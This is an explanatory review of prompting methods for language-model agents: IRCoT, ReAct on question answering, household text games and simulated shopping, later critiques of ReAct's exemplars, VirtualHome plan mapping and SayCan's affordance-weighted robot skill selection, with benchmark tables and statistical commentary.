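The prompt starts with a list of paragraphs, each under the title of its Wikipedia page, followed by the question and the reasoning so far. The process runs like this:

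1. The software searches with the question itself and puts the results in the prompt.
2. The model continues the reasoning. The software keeps the first new sentence and discards the rest.
3. The software searches with that sentence and adds the new paragraphs, up to a total of 15.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a sentence contains "answer is" or the model has written eight sentences.
5. The model receives all the paragraphs and answers the question from the beginning with a new chain of thought.

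For Lost Gravity, the first sentence would name the manufacturer, Mack Rides, which the question does not mention. The next search can then use that name to find the company's page.

Khot and colleagues wrote chains of thought for 20 questions from each dataset and put as many as would fit in the prompt, up to 15. With each chain they included the paragraphs that support the answer and a few irrelevant ones, because a real search would return both. The exemplars did not have to be perfect, and one wrongly describes Polk County, Florida, as a city with 15,140 inhabitants.

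The paper's main model was code-davinci-002, a base model, although the paper calls it GPT3. The table shows its F1 scores on 500 questions from each dataset. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer, so it is usually higher than exact match.

| Dataset | No search | One search with the question | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 47.5 | 53.6 | 60.7 |
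| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.2 | 54.8 | 68.0 |
| MuSiQue | 25.2 | 29.4 | 36.5 |
| IIRC | 52.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

On the first three datasets, repeated searching scored 7 to 13 points higher than a single search. On IIRC it scored no higher, even though IRCoT found far more of the relevant paragraphs. Khot and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned the facts for IIRC in pretraining, and its score without any search supports this.

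The same tests were repeated with Flan-T5, a family of smaller instruction-tuned models. The 3-billion-parameter version with IRCoT scored higher than code-davinci-002 with a single search on the three datasets compared, although the two models differ in tuning as well as size. IRCoT takes more computation than a single search because it calls the model once for every sentence of reasoning.

### Thoughts and actions in ReAct

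In IRCoT, the software searches after every sentence, whether or not the model needs more information. ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published two months earlier, lets the model's output determine when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

Yao and colleagues start from a standard description of an agent in an environment. At time t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set of possible actions A. Its choice can depend on everything so far, which they call the context:

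cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each action in that context. In ReAct the policy is the prompted language model.

The right action can be hard to get from the context in one step. After several searches, for example, the model may have to compare two dates on different pages before it can answer. ReAct therefore also allows thoughts, which come from the set of all language L, and the full set of actions becomes A ∪ L. After an action from A, the context grows by the action and the observation that follows:

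cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

After a thought âₜ there is no observation, so the context grows only by the thought itself:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

The language space L is unlimited, so a system learning useful thoughts from scratch would have far too many to try. Yao and colleagues therefore use a large pretrained model, which already assigns much higher probability to sensible text than to nonsense.

For questions about facts, the model can take three Wikipedia actions: search, lookup and finish. If no page has the title searched for, the software returns the titles of five similar pages. Each lookup returns the next sentence containing the given string on the page.

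This search tool is weak because it mostly requires the exact name of a page, while better retrieval systems can find a passage from a loose description. Yao and colleagues chose it deliberately, to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model reason its way to the right page.

Yao and colleagues wrote six exemplars for HotpotQA by hand. The first asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. The exemplar has five steps:

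1. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. The search returns the start of the page, which doesn't mention an eastern sector.
2. The next thought notes that this is missing. A lookup of "eastern sector" returns a sentence that names the High Plains.
3. The third thought is that the elevation of the High Plains is still needed. A search for that name returns a notice that it can mean either of two regions.
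4. The fourth thought selects the region in the United States. A search for its full title returns a passage that gives the elevation as 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last thought states the answer, and the finish action submits it.

Two of the four calls to Wikipedia don't return what the writer wanted, and each failure is followed by a thought that addresses it. The prompt therefore shows the model how to recover from a bad result as well as how to use a good one.

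The FEVER prompt has a single line of instructions followed by three exemplars, one for each possible verdict. One exemplar checks the claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the American singles chart in 2003. The searches confirm the position but not the year, so the exemplar ends with a verdict of "not enough information".

In both sets of exemplars a thought comes before every action, whereas those for games and shopping include thoughts only here and there.

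| Design | Text used for the search | When it searches | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues | The question | Once, at the start | Gopher-280B, base |
| Self-Ask | A sub-question from the model | After each sub-question | text-davinci-002, instruction-tuned |
| IRCoT | The question, then each sentence of reasoning | At the start and after each sentence | code-davinci-002, base |
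| ReAct | A page title or string from the model | Whenever the model writes a search or lookup | PaLM-540B, base |

### Did ReAct give more correct answers?

HotpotQA normally comes with the passages that contain the answer, but Yao and colleagues gave their models only the questions. They also gave the models only the claims from FEVER, a dataset that labels each claim by whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information to decide.

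All the prompts use the same questions so that the methods can be compared fairly. The action-only prompt leaves out the thoughts, the chain-of-thought prompt leaves out the actions and observations, and the standard prompt contains only questions and answers. All results in the table except the last row are for PaLM-540B.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | FEVER, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7% | 57.1% |
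| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Action only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Vote first, ReAct if the vote is weak | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| ReAct first, vote if ReAct runs out of steps | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Best supervised system | 67.5% | 89.5% |

With ReAct, the model could search Wikipedia, but on HotpotQA it scored lower than with chain of thought and slightly lower than when it answered directly from memory. On FEVER, ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain of thought. Yao and colleagues point out that a false claim in FEVER may differ from the truth only in a small detail, so having the exact text helps. For example, one claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. The model agreed with that date when it used chain of thought, but with ReAct it found a page that gave 2007.

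Thoughts helped a little. ReAct scored 1.7 points above the action-only prompt on HotpotQA and 2.0 points above it on FEVER.

The gap between ReAct and chain of thought on HotpotQA could easily be chance. *ReAct Prompting*, the page that accompanies the released code, lists PaLM-540B with ReAct at 29.4% on HotpotQA and 62.2% on FEVER, on 500 random questions from each. Those scores are 2.0 and 1.3 points higher than the ones in the paper's main table. With 500 questions, a score near 29% has a standard error of about two points, so the result is better evidence that the two methods were about equal on HotpotQA than that either was better.

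Yao and colleagues report that all the prompting methods scored far below the best supervised systems, which were trained on about 140,000 examples for HotpotQA and 90,000 for FEVER. The gap on FEVER may be smaller than it looks, because the 89.5% in the table may come from an easier version of the task. Some researchers score FEVER with only two labels, leaving out claims without enough information to judge. For the version with three labels, Lazaridou and colleagues give 73.2% as the best result.

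### When to search and when to rely on memory

ReAct and chain of thought fail in different ways, so Yao and colleagues combined them. They replaced the single chain of thought with a majority vote over the answers from several chains, and tried two rules for switching between this method and ReAct.

Under the first rule, the model starts with ReAct, and the software switches to the vote if ReAct gives no answer within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. By then ReAct is unlikely to succeed, since only 0.84% of the runs that ended correctly on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used every step.

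Under the second rule, the software starts with the vote and turns to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes, which means 10 or fewer with 21 samples. Disagreement among the samples suggests that the model can't reliably recall the facts, so it makes sense to look them up.

Both rules are simple tests that the surrounding program applies without asking the model whether it knows the answer. Yao and colleagues nevertheless describe this as letting the model decide when to switch.

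The first rule did better on HotpotQA and the second on FEVER. On HotpotQA, the best combination scored 7.7 points above ReAct alone, but voting without Wikipedia already scored 6.0 points above it. Adding Wikipedia to the vote raised the score by only 1.7 points on HotpotQA, compared with 4.2 on FEVER. Yao and colleagues chose the better rule for each dataset after seeing the scores, so the best figures are slightly optimistic.

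The combinations also needed fewer samples, matching the score of the 21-chain vote with three to five chains of thought. Comparing the number of chains overstates the saving, because every ReAct run also involves several calls to the model.

### Why did the answers go wrong?

Yao and colleagues randomly sampled about 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA answers from each method, 200 in total. They read the reasoning behind each answer and sorted it by hand. They use "hallucination" to mean that the model made up a fact or a piece of reasoning.

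| Outcome | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Facts and reasoning also correct | 94% | 86% |
| Some facts or reasoning hallucinated | 6% | 14% |
| **Incorrect answers** | | |
| Reasoning error, including repetitive loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Hallucination | 0% | 56% |
| Right answer in different words from the reference | 29% | 28% |

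Hallucination was the main cause of chain-of-thought failures but caused none of ReAct's. In one chain-of-thought failure, the model was asked when an organisation in the Bronx first published a scientific journal. It answered 1916 without explanation, but the reference answer is 1909.

However, it made many more reasoning errors. Some were the repetitive loops that the step limit cuts short. Yao and colleagues suspect that always choosing the most probable next token contributed to these loops, and they think the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation makes the reasoning less flexible. In another failure, the question listed nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The model began searching for the nine one at a time, which would have taken more steps than it was allowed. A search for the show might have been enough.

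Poor search results caused a further 23% of ReAct's failures. Yao and colleagues found that the model had trouble recovering from a search that returned nothing informative. A similar failure occurred on FEVER, with the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program. The model read the start of a page about the word "Soyuz", searched for the American space program and found no mention of Soyuz there. It answered that there was not enough information, when the correct answer was that Wikipedia refutes the claim. Chain-of-thought prompting also failed, labeling the claim true because NASA and Russia had worked together on the International Space Station.

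The percentages in the table are shares of the correct or incorrect answers, so they don't show how common each problem was overall. Multiplying them by each method's score on HotpotQA gives a rough estimate:

| Share of all HotpotQA answers (estimated) | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with correct facts and reasoning | 26% | 25% |
| Correct, with some hallucination | 2% | 4% |
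| Wrong through hallucination | 0% | 40% |
| Wrong through a reasoning error | 34% | 11% |
| Wrong through a failed search | 17% | not applicable |
| Right answer in different words, marked wrong | 21% | 20% |

ReAct removed a problem that affected about 40% of chain-of-thought answers, but its additional reasoning errors and failed searches affected about as many, so better grounding in facts did not raise its score. The two methods were correct for the right reasons about equally often, so chain of thought's small lead seems to come from answers that were right by luck.

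ReAct also got some answers right by luck. One question was which of two board games, *San Marco* and *About Time*, came out first. The model found a page about a district of Venice called San Marco and recalled a 2013 film called *About Time*. It concluded that San Marco came first, which was correct.

The zero for hallucination may be too low. With about 50 failures in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 6%. Yao and colleagues did the labelling themselves, and they could not have done it blind, because a ReAct record is easy to recognise. Some cases may also be in the wrong category. Their example of a right answer in different words is a question about the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. The model answered "Israeli" and the reference is "Israel-American". But the model gave the nationality of Amos Tversky, and economists usually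 credit the game to Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, so this looks more like a factual error than a difference in wording.

Some of the difference in hallucination may also come from how the exemplars were written rather than from access to Wikipedia. In the chain-of-thought prompt for HotpotQA, every exemplar presents its facts as certain, and none includes a statement that a fact is missing. The ReAct exemplars include several such statements. A model that continues the chain-of-thought pattern will tend to produce a definite fact whether or not it has one.

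Even so, the difference between 56% and 0% is too large for these problems to explain, and IRCoT provides separate evidence that searching reduces false statements. Khot and colleagues checked the chains of thought that code-davinci-002 wrote for 40 questions from each dataset, and counted those with at least one false fact. The count was highest without search and lower with a single search. IRCoT reduced it by a further 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

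In tests by Khot and colleagues, the answers also became more accurate. IRCoT reached 49.3% exact match on HotpotQA, versus 35.1% for the best combination of ReAct and voting. They warn that this is not a direct comparison, since the models, text collections and test questions all differed. The search tool is one plausible reason for the gap. IRCoT's search tool can return any paragraph that shares words with the query, so a sentence used as a query may find the evidence even if it is only roughly right. ReAct's search tool usually needs the exact title of a page.

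## How did ReAct prompts handle household games and online shopping?

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a set of text games about household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. These tasks require more steps than answering a question from Wikipedia, which usually takes a few searches. Finding an object in an unfamiliar house, for example, can take dozens of steps. Written thoughts raised the success rate far more on these tasks than on HotpotQA or FEVER. Later critics argued that the thoughts contributed little, and that the model succeeded because the exemplars closely resembled the test tasks.

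### Household chores as text games

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced text versions of ALFRED, a benchmark in which an agent sees simulated rooms as images and moves through them. Each game starts with a list of the furniture in a room and a goal, such as putting a spray bottle on the toilet. The player types commands like "go to cabinet 1", and the game returns a description of the result. Players can see objects only after reaching their location, so they spend much of the game searching. If a command fails, the game returns "Nothing happens" without giving a reason.

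The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, putting two objects somewhere, examining an object under a lamp, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it in its place. Yao and colleagues used the 134 "unseen" test games, which take place in rooms that don't appear in the 3,553 training games.

The tasks are much easier as text games than in the simulated rooms. A single command to heat a potato replaces a series of physical movements, and the player doesn't have to recognise anything in an image. BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained, completed 35% of the unseen tasks as text games but 10% in the simulated rooms. Yao and colleagues tested ReAct only on the text games.

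### Two exemplars and a few thoughts

An ALFWorld game can take even an expert program more than 50 steps, so Yao and colleagues included thoughts in the exemplars only where they were most useful, rather than before every action as they did for HotpotQA. Following these exemplars, the model may write several actions in a row without a thought. The exemplar thoughts divide the goal into subgoals, note when a subgoal is complete, name the next one, and suggest where an object is likely to be.

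Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reprint one of these exemplars, in which the player must find an apple and put it on a side table. The first thought lists places where an apple might be, starting with the fridge. The player then checks the fridge, three dining tables, the side table, a countertop and a sink before finding an apple in the garbage can. In another thought, the player notes that the apple now has to go on the side table, then finishes the task with two more commands. The software returns "OK." after each thought, which gives the model no new information.

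Yao and colleagues picked three training games at random for each task type and wrote a record of solving each one, for 18 records in total. Each prompt contains two of the three records for its task type, in either order, so there are six possible prompts per type. One run through the 134 games uses one prompt per type. The action-only prompts use the same records with the thoughts removed.

The prompt therefore always includes two solved games of the type the model is about to play. If the task is to heat a potato, for example, both solved games involve heating something else.

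### What the thoughts added

All results in the table except BUTLER's are for PaLM-540B. The figures in brackets are the numbers of test games, and the others are success rates in per cent.

| Method | Put (24) | Clean (31) | Heat (23) | Cool (21) | Examine (18) | Put two (17) | All (134) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only, best of 6 | 88 | 42 | 74 | 67 | 72 | 41 | 45 |
| ReAct, average | 65 | 39 | 83 | 76 | 55 | 24 | 57 |
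| ReAct, best of 6 | 92 | 58 | 96 | 86 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| Limited thoughts, average | 55 | 59 | 60 | 55 | 23 | 24 | 48 |
| Limited thoughts, best of 6 | 62 | 68 | 87 | 57 | 39 | 33 | 53 |
| BUTLER, best of 8 | 46 | 39 | 74 | 100 | 22 | 24 | 37 |

ReAct's worst run scored 48%, above the best action-only run. Across the six runs, ReAct solved 33% to 90% more games than the action-only prompt built from the same records, and 62% more on average. This implies an action-only average of roughly 35%. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of the state of the game. In one game it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one.

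The choice of examples mattered almost as much as the thoughts. ReAct's scores varied by 23 points across runs that differed only in which two of the three records the prompts contained and in what order.

The scores for the six task types in the "best" rows also don't add up to the overall scores. ReAct's best scores by type amount to 101 of 134 games, or 75%, rather than 71%, so they must come from different runs. The best scores for the action-only prompts amount to 85 games, or 63%, rather than 45%. Using the best prompt for each type therefore shrinks the gap from 26 points to 12. Picking prompts after seeing the test scores tends to help the more erratic method, so the averages are a better guide to what thoughts add. But someone who could try several exemplars for each type might gain less from thoughts than the 26-point gap between the best runs.

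### How much better was ReAct than a trained agent?

Yao and colleagues report in their abstract that ReAct beat imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy expert play, by 34 points on ALFWorld. This figure compares ReAct's best run (71%) with the best of eight runs for BUTLER, the imitation learning agent (37%). ReAct's average was 20 points above BUTLER's best, which is closer to the margin a person could expect from writing one set of prompts and running it once.

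The baseline may also be too low. Yao and colleagues describe BUTLER as trained on about 100,000 expert records for each task type, but its 37% is close to the 35% that Shridhar and colleagues report for a single agent trained on all six types together. Their agents trained on only one type solved between 39% and 91% of the unseen text games of that type, or about 68% when weighted by the number of games. Shridhar and colleagues chose the best of eight agents for each type, so the comparable ReAct figure is the 75% from the best prompt for each type, which is a lead of about 7 points.

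Yao and colleagues also left out a stronger competitor than BUTLER. They mention in a footnote that in 2021 Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret fine-tuned GPT-2, a much smaller model, on the 3,553 training games and did much better than BUTLER. They excluded it because it had learned all the task types together, while they tested ReAct on one type at a time. This difference doesn't obviously favour GPT-2, since Shridhar and colleagues' agents did worse when they learned all the types together. The footnote doesn't give GPT-2's score, so readers can't tell from it which method was better.

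ReAct still needed far less data than these agents. It performed nearly as well or better with 18 handwritten records and no training on the game, though its model was vastly larger.

### Did the kind of thought matter?

Yao and colleagues also tested whether any regular commentary would have helped as much. They based the test on Inner Monologue, an earlier robot system that adds feedback about the scene to the prompt. They rewrote the exemplars with more frequent thoughts, limited to breaking down the current goal and stating the current subgoal. The thoughts left out when a subgoal was complete, what came next and where an object might be.

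The best run with these limited thoughts scored 53%, compared with 71% for ReAct. The averages were closer, at 48% and 57%. The limited thoughts did better only on cleaning tasks. According to Yao and colleagues, the model often misjudged whether it had finished a subgoal, and many runs failed because it didn't look in likely places.

This suggests that the content of the thoughts affected PaLM's performance, but the rewritten exemplars also changed how often thoughts appeared, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content. The average with limited thoughts was still higher than the best action-only run, so a simple reminder of the current subgoal may account for a good part of the gain.

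### Shopping for an exact match

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built the *WebShop* site from 1,181,436 real products collected from Amazon. Shunyu Yao is the first author of both *WebShop* and *ReAct*. Crowd workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions, such as a request for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. The agent can type a search or click a button, such as a product title or a colour, and the task ends when it clicks "Buy".

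The software then compares the purchase with the instruction and computes a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + price met) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The type match lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product, such as butter when the instruction was for plant-based meat.

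One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. It sets four conditions, which are two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit. An agent that buys waterproof sneakers in the right colour for $80, but with hard soles, meets three of them and gets a reward of 0.75.

WebShop's score is the average reward multiplied by 100, while its success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. The sneakers would add 75 points to the total that is averaged for the score, but nothing to the success rate. A simple rule that searches for the whole instruction and buys the first result, without choosing any options, scores 45.6 but has a success rate of only 9.6%. Any purchase that meets every condition counts as a success, even if it isn't the product the instruction's writer had in mind.

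Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on 500 instructions, with a single exemplar in the prompt.

| Method | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action only, PaLM-540B | 62.3 | 30.1% |
| ReAct, PaLM-540B | 66.6 | 40.0% |
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6% |

A prompt with one exemplar and no thoughts matched an agent trained on 1,012 human shopping records. Adding thoughts raised the success rate by 9.9 points, a gain too large to attribute to chance with 500 instructions. The score rose by only 4.3 points, so thoughts probably helped most by turning near misses into full matches. In one case, the model generated a thought that related the request for a "space-saving" ottoman bench to the listed size of 39 by 18 by 18 inches, and ended with the conclusion that the bench seemed a good buy.

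The result also held up fairly well on a second model. *ReAct Prompting* lists a success rate of 35.8% for the GPT-3 version.

The human experts were the best seven of 13 crowd workers the *WebShop* team trained for the task. Yao and colleagues note that some workers lacked the necessary patience and consistency, so 59.6% is probably not the most that people can achieve. The experts looked at more products and reworded their searches more often than the prompted model did.

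### Do the exemplars do most of the work?

Verma and colleagues at Arizona State University challenged the ALFWorld results in May 2024. They kept Yao and colleagues' code and changed one part of the exemplars at a time to see which parts the success rate depended on. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct on all 134 games. To save money, they tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on only 60 games, ten of each type.

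Some versions of the prompt changed the thoughts. One put them all at the start as a single plan. Another replaced each thought with placebo advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. A third added two failed commands to each exemplar. Verma and colleagues treat this third version as a weaker form of guidance, but the prompt they print for it contains no thoughts.

The researchers also made the exemplars less like the test game. They replaced the names of objects and furniture with synonyms, or took one or both of the solved games from a different task type.

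*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) revises the first version for a journal, adding action-only prompts and more models. The table gives the paper's ALFWorld success rates in per cent.

| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 34.3 | 44 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
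| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Failed commands added | 43.3 | 47 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50 |
| One exemplar of another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20 | 60 |
| Both exemplars of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Both papers attribute ReAct's performance to the model retrieving and adapting steps from very similar solved examples, not to any real ability to reason about the task. They conclude that neither the content of the thoughts nor their position between actions explains the performance.

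The evidence on whether thoughts help is mixed. ReAct prompts did worse than action-only prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo and much worse on GPT-4, but better on Claude and one other model. Those two models did worse when placebo thoughts replaced the real ones. Claude's success rate fell from 56.6% to 30%, which suggests that the content of its thoughts mattered.

Sampling error makes the smaller differences hard to interpret. With 60 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so Claude's 13-point gain from ReAct over action-only prompts could be due to chance. The confidence intervals that Bhambri and colleagues report are the right width for 100 games but too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude. The 2024 paper also gives ReAct's success rate on GPT-3.5-Instruct as 44.7%, which would put it level with action-only prompts.

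The case against alternating thoughts and actions is stronger. All three OpenAI models succeeded more often with the whole plan at the start than with ReAct, and the small drop for Claude could be chance. The plan-first prompts still contain useful thoughts, and they did better than action-only prompts on every model except GPT-4. ALFWorld tasks of the same type have much the same plan, so a model may not need to revise it along the way.

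### How fair were the changes to the exemplars?

The synonym test was flawed because the software replaced strings of letters even inside longer words. In the exemplars, the command "open" became "oballpointpen" because it contains "pen", and "potato" became "saucepanato". A model that followed these exemplars faithfully would have typed commands that the game doesn't accept, so the collapse in GPT-3.5-Turbo's score doesn't show that it couldn't handle synonyms. More surprisingly, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude lost only a few points, which is hard to explain if they were simply copying the exemplars.

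Exemplars from another task type caused the largest and most consistent drop, with every model scoring below 7% when both exemplars changed. But this test also removed information the model needed, because the prompt doesn't list the commands and the model can learn them only from the exemplars. For example, Verma and colleagues used "put" exemplars for heating tasks, and those contain no heating command. In at least four of the six pairings, the exemplars lacked a command that the task required.

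Two smaller experiments avoid this problem. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate on tasks that involved putting two objects somewhere fell from 52% to 9% when its exemplars showed only one object. On tasks that only involved putting an object away, its success rate fell from 18% to 0% when the exemplars also showed heating the object. In both cases, the exemplars showed every command the tasks required. The model apparently couldn't repeat a procedure it had just seen, or leave out a step, which is good evidence for the critics' view.

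Finding similar exemplars may be less of a burden than they suggest, though. Prompts with one exemplar of each of the six task types did about as well as the original prompts on three of the four models, and were too long for the fourth, GPT-3.5-Instruct. A single prompt can therefore cover several known task types, as long as it includes an exemplar of each.

### Do the findings apply to PaLM?

Yao and colleagues never gave PaLM exemplars of the wrong type, so their experiments can't rule out that it depended on similar ones. The 23-point spread between their runs suggests that it was sensitive to the exemplars too. Similarity may explain why prompting worked at all on ALFWorld, but it can't explain why ReAct beat the action-only prompts with PaLM. Both used the same solved games and differed only in the thoughts, so the thoughts explain the improvement.

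The models in the critique also differ from PaLM in ways that affect the results. They were further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and some had trouble keeping to the format that PaLM continued. Claude models scored zero until Verma and colleagues added an instruction to give only one action at a time, but the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate to 1%. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it added explanations to its commands, which the software rejected, so its score is weak evidence of whether it could plan the task. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more tolerant parser because they wanted all the models to face the same conditions.

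A similar problem may have affected their WebShop tests, in which no model or prompt succeeded more than 9% of the time. Bhambri and colleagues didn't have the original 500 instructions, so they drew new ones at random, and they suggest that the new tasks no longer resembled the exemplar. That seems unlikely to explain a fall from 40%, because Yao and colleagues also used only one exemplar in their prompt, and the new instructions came from the same collection of about 12,000. Every result was also below the 9.6% success rate of the rule that buys the first search result. This suggests a problem with the setup or the output format, although Bhambri and colleagues don't identify one.

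Further training doesn't always cause these difficulties, since the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did better than PaLM on ALFWorld. Still, the finding that thoughts can hurt performance may well hold for many later models. In one failed run reported by Bhambri and colleagues, the model had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found an empty shelf, wrote that it needed a different one because this one was empty, and kept searching. Later tests of agents that talk with users also found that requiring thoughts often lowers the success rate.

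The most useful missing experiment would prompt PaLM-540B with exemplars from the wrong task type, with and without thoughts. Google has since withdrawn the model, so outside researchers can't run this experiment.

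## How did SayCan choose a robot's next step?

For each skill, SayCan multiplied the language model's probability for the skill's description by the skill's estimated chance of success from where the robot stood, which Ahn and colleagues call its affordance. It chose the skill with the highest product.

A robot's plan may include a step the robot has no skill for, or one it could do elsewhere but not in its current surroundings, such as picking up a sponge that isn't in view. These problems rarely arise when a model searches Wikipedia. Another group had tackled the first problem a few months earlier.

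### Household plans in VirtualHome

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (January 2022), Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 and Codex could plan everyday chores. They used VirtualHome, a simulated house in which a character follows a list of simple steps. VirtualHome has 42 kinds of action, such as walking, opening and grabbing, which combine with the available objects to give 47,522 allowed steps. Despite "zero-shot" in the title, every prompt contained one solved chore, followed by the name of a new one, such as "brush teeth".

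The models' plans read well but could seldom be executed. A step such as "microwave the chocolate milk" can't be matched to an action and an object in VirtualHome, and a plan to take milk from the fridge fails if no earlier step opens its door.

Huang and colleagues therefore had software replace each step with the closest allowed one while the model was still writing the plan. The model writes one or more versions of the next step. A second, smaller language model converts each version â and each allowed step a into a vector, and the software picks the allowed step with the highest value of:

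similarity(â, a) + β × P(â)

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, P(â) is the average log probability of the tokens in â, and β is a weight of 0.3. An allowed step scores well if its meaning is close to something the model wrote with high probability. The software adds that step to the prompt in its standard wording, and the model continues from there. For the exemplar, the software picks the chore with the most similar name from a stock of 204.

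The researchers measured whether plans for 88 new chores were executable and correct. A plan was executable if VirtualHome could parse every step and no condition, such as a closed door, prevented a step from happening. To judge correctness, ten people answered yes or no to whether the steps would complete the chore.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, free text | 7.79% | 77.86% |
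| GPT-3 175B, mapped to allowed steps | 73.05% | 66.13% |
| Codex 12B, free text | 18.07% | 64.87% |
| Codex 12B, mapped to allowed steps | 78.57% | 54.88% |
| People | 100% | 70.05% |

Mapping raised the share of executable plans by 60 to 65 percentage points but lowered correctness by 10 to 12 points. Some of the loss came from steps that no single action matches, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste. Other plans ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks some of the actions and objects that the chores need. These gaps also limited the people, who had to build their plans from the allowed steps, so GPT-3's higher score for free text isn't evidence that it planned better than they did.

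An executable plan is of little use if it doesn't accomplish the task. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 produced executable plans 39.40% of the time, well above the rate for GPT-3's free text, but mostly by repeating the example plan, which was written for a different chore.

Huang and colleagues don't give the exact names of their GPT-3 and Codex models. They describe the models as pretrained and cite the original papers, so these were probably base models. However, Yao and colleagues later cited the same GPT-3 paper for a tuned model.

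Neither model received information about the state of the house. Mapping ensures that "grab milk" is a permitted step, but it can't show whether the house has any milk.

### SayCan's loop

Ahn and colleagues used a mobile robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper, in an office kitchen with 15 objects and 5 known locations. Its skills were going to a place or an object, picking up an object and putting it down. Each skill had a short description, an affordance function and a policy, which is the controller that produces the movements.

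For each instruction, the system runs the following loop:

1. The program puts the instruction after 17 exemplars, written as a dialogue in which a person makes a request and a robot replies with numbered steps.
2. It computes the probability that the language model gives to each skill's description as the next step.
3. It computes each skill's affordance from the robot's present state.
4. It multiplies the two numbers for each skill and selects the skill with the highest product.
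5. The robot carries out that skill, and the program adds the description to the prompt.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the program selects "done".

The paper writes the choice as:

π = argmax p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i)

Here π is a skill, ℓ_π is its description, i is the instruction, s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and c_π is the event that the robot completes the skill successfully. The first factor is the affordance, and the second is the language model's probability. After the first step, this probability also depends on the steps already in the prompt. The argmax is the skill with the largest product.

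The robot needs the skill most likely to bring the instruction closer to completion. Ahn and colleagues assume that a skill makes progress with probability p(ℓ_π | i) if it succeeds and makes no progress if it fails. Their formula therefore multiplies p(ℓ_π | i) by the probability that the skill succeeds, which gives a number proportional to the probability of progress.

The first assumption is loose because a language model's probability measures how well words continue a text, which is only a rough guide to whether an action is useful. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling in a description, or "a" in place of "an", could cause problems with the scores. The second assumption treats all failures alike, so a grasp that knocks over a glass counts the same as one that misses it. The rule also accounts for only one step at a time.

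### An example in which the affordance changes the choice

Suppose someone says they have spilled a drink, and the robot is at a table with no sponge in view. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.291 |
| Go to the trash can | 0.06 | 0.96 | 0.058 |
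| Put down the sponge | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model scores "pick up the sponge" highest, but the robot can't grasp a sponge it isn't near, so that skill has a low affordance and the robot chooses "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot has reached the sponge, the prompt includes that step and the affordance for picking up the sponge rises. If the affordance is now 0.90 and the language model gives the skill 0.80, the product is 0.72, and the robot picks up the sponge.

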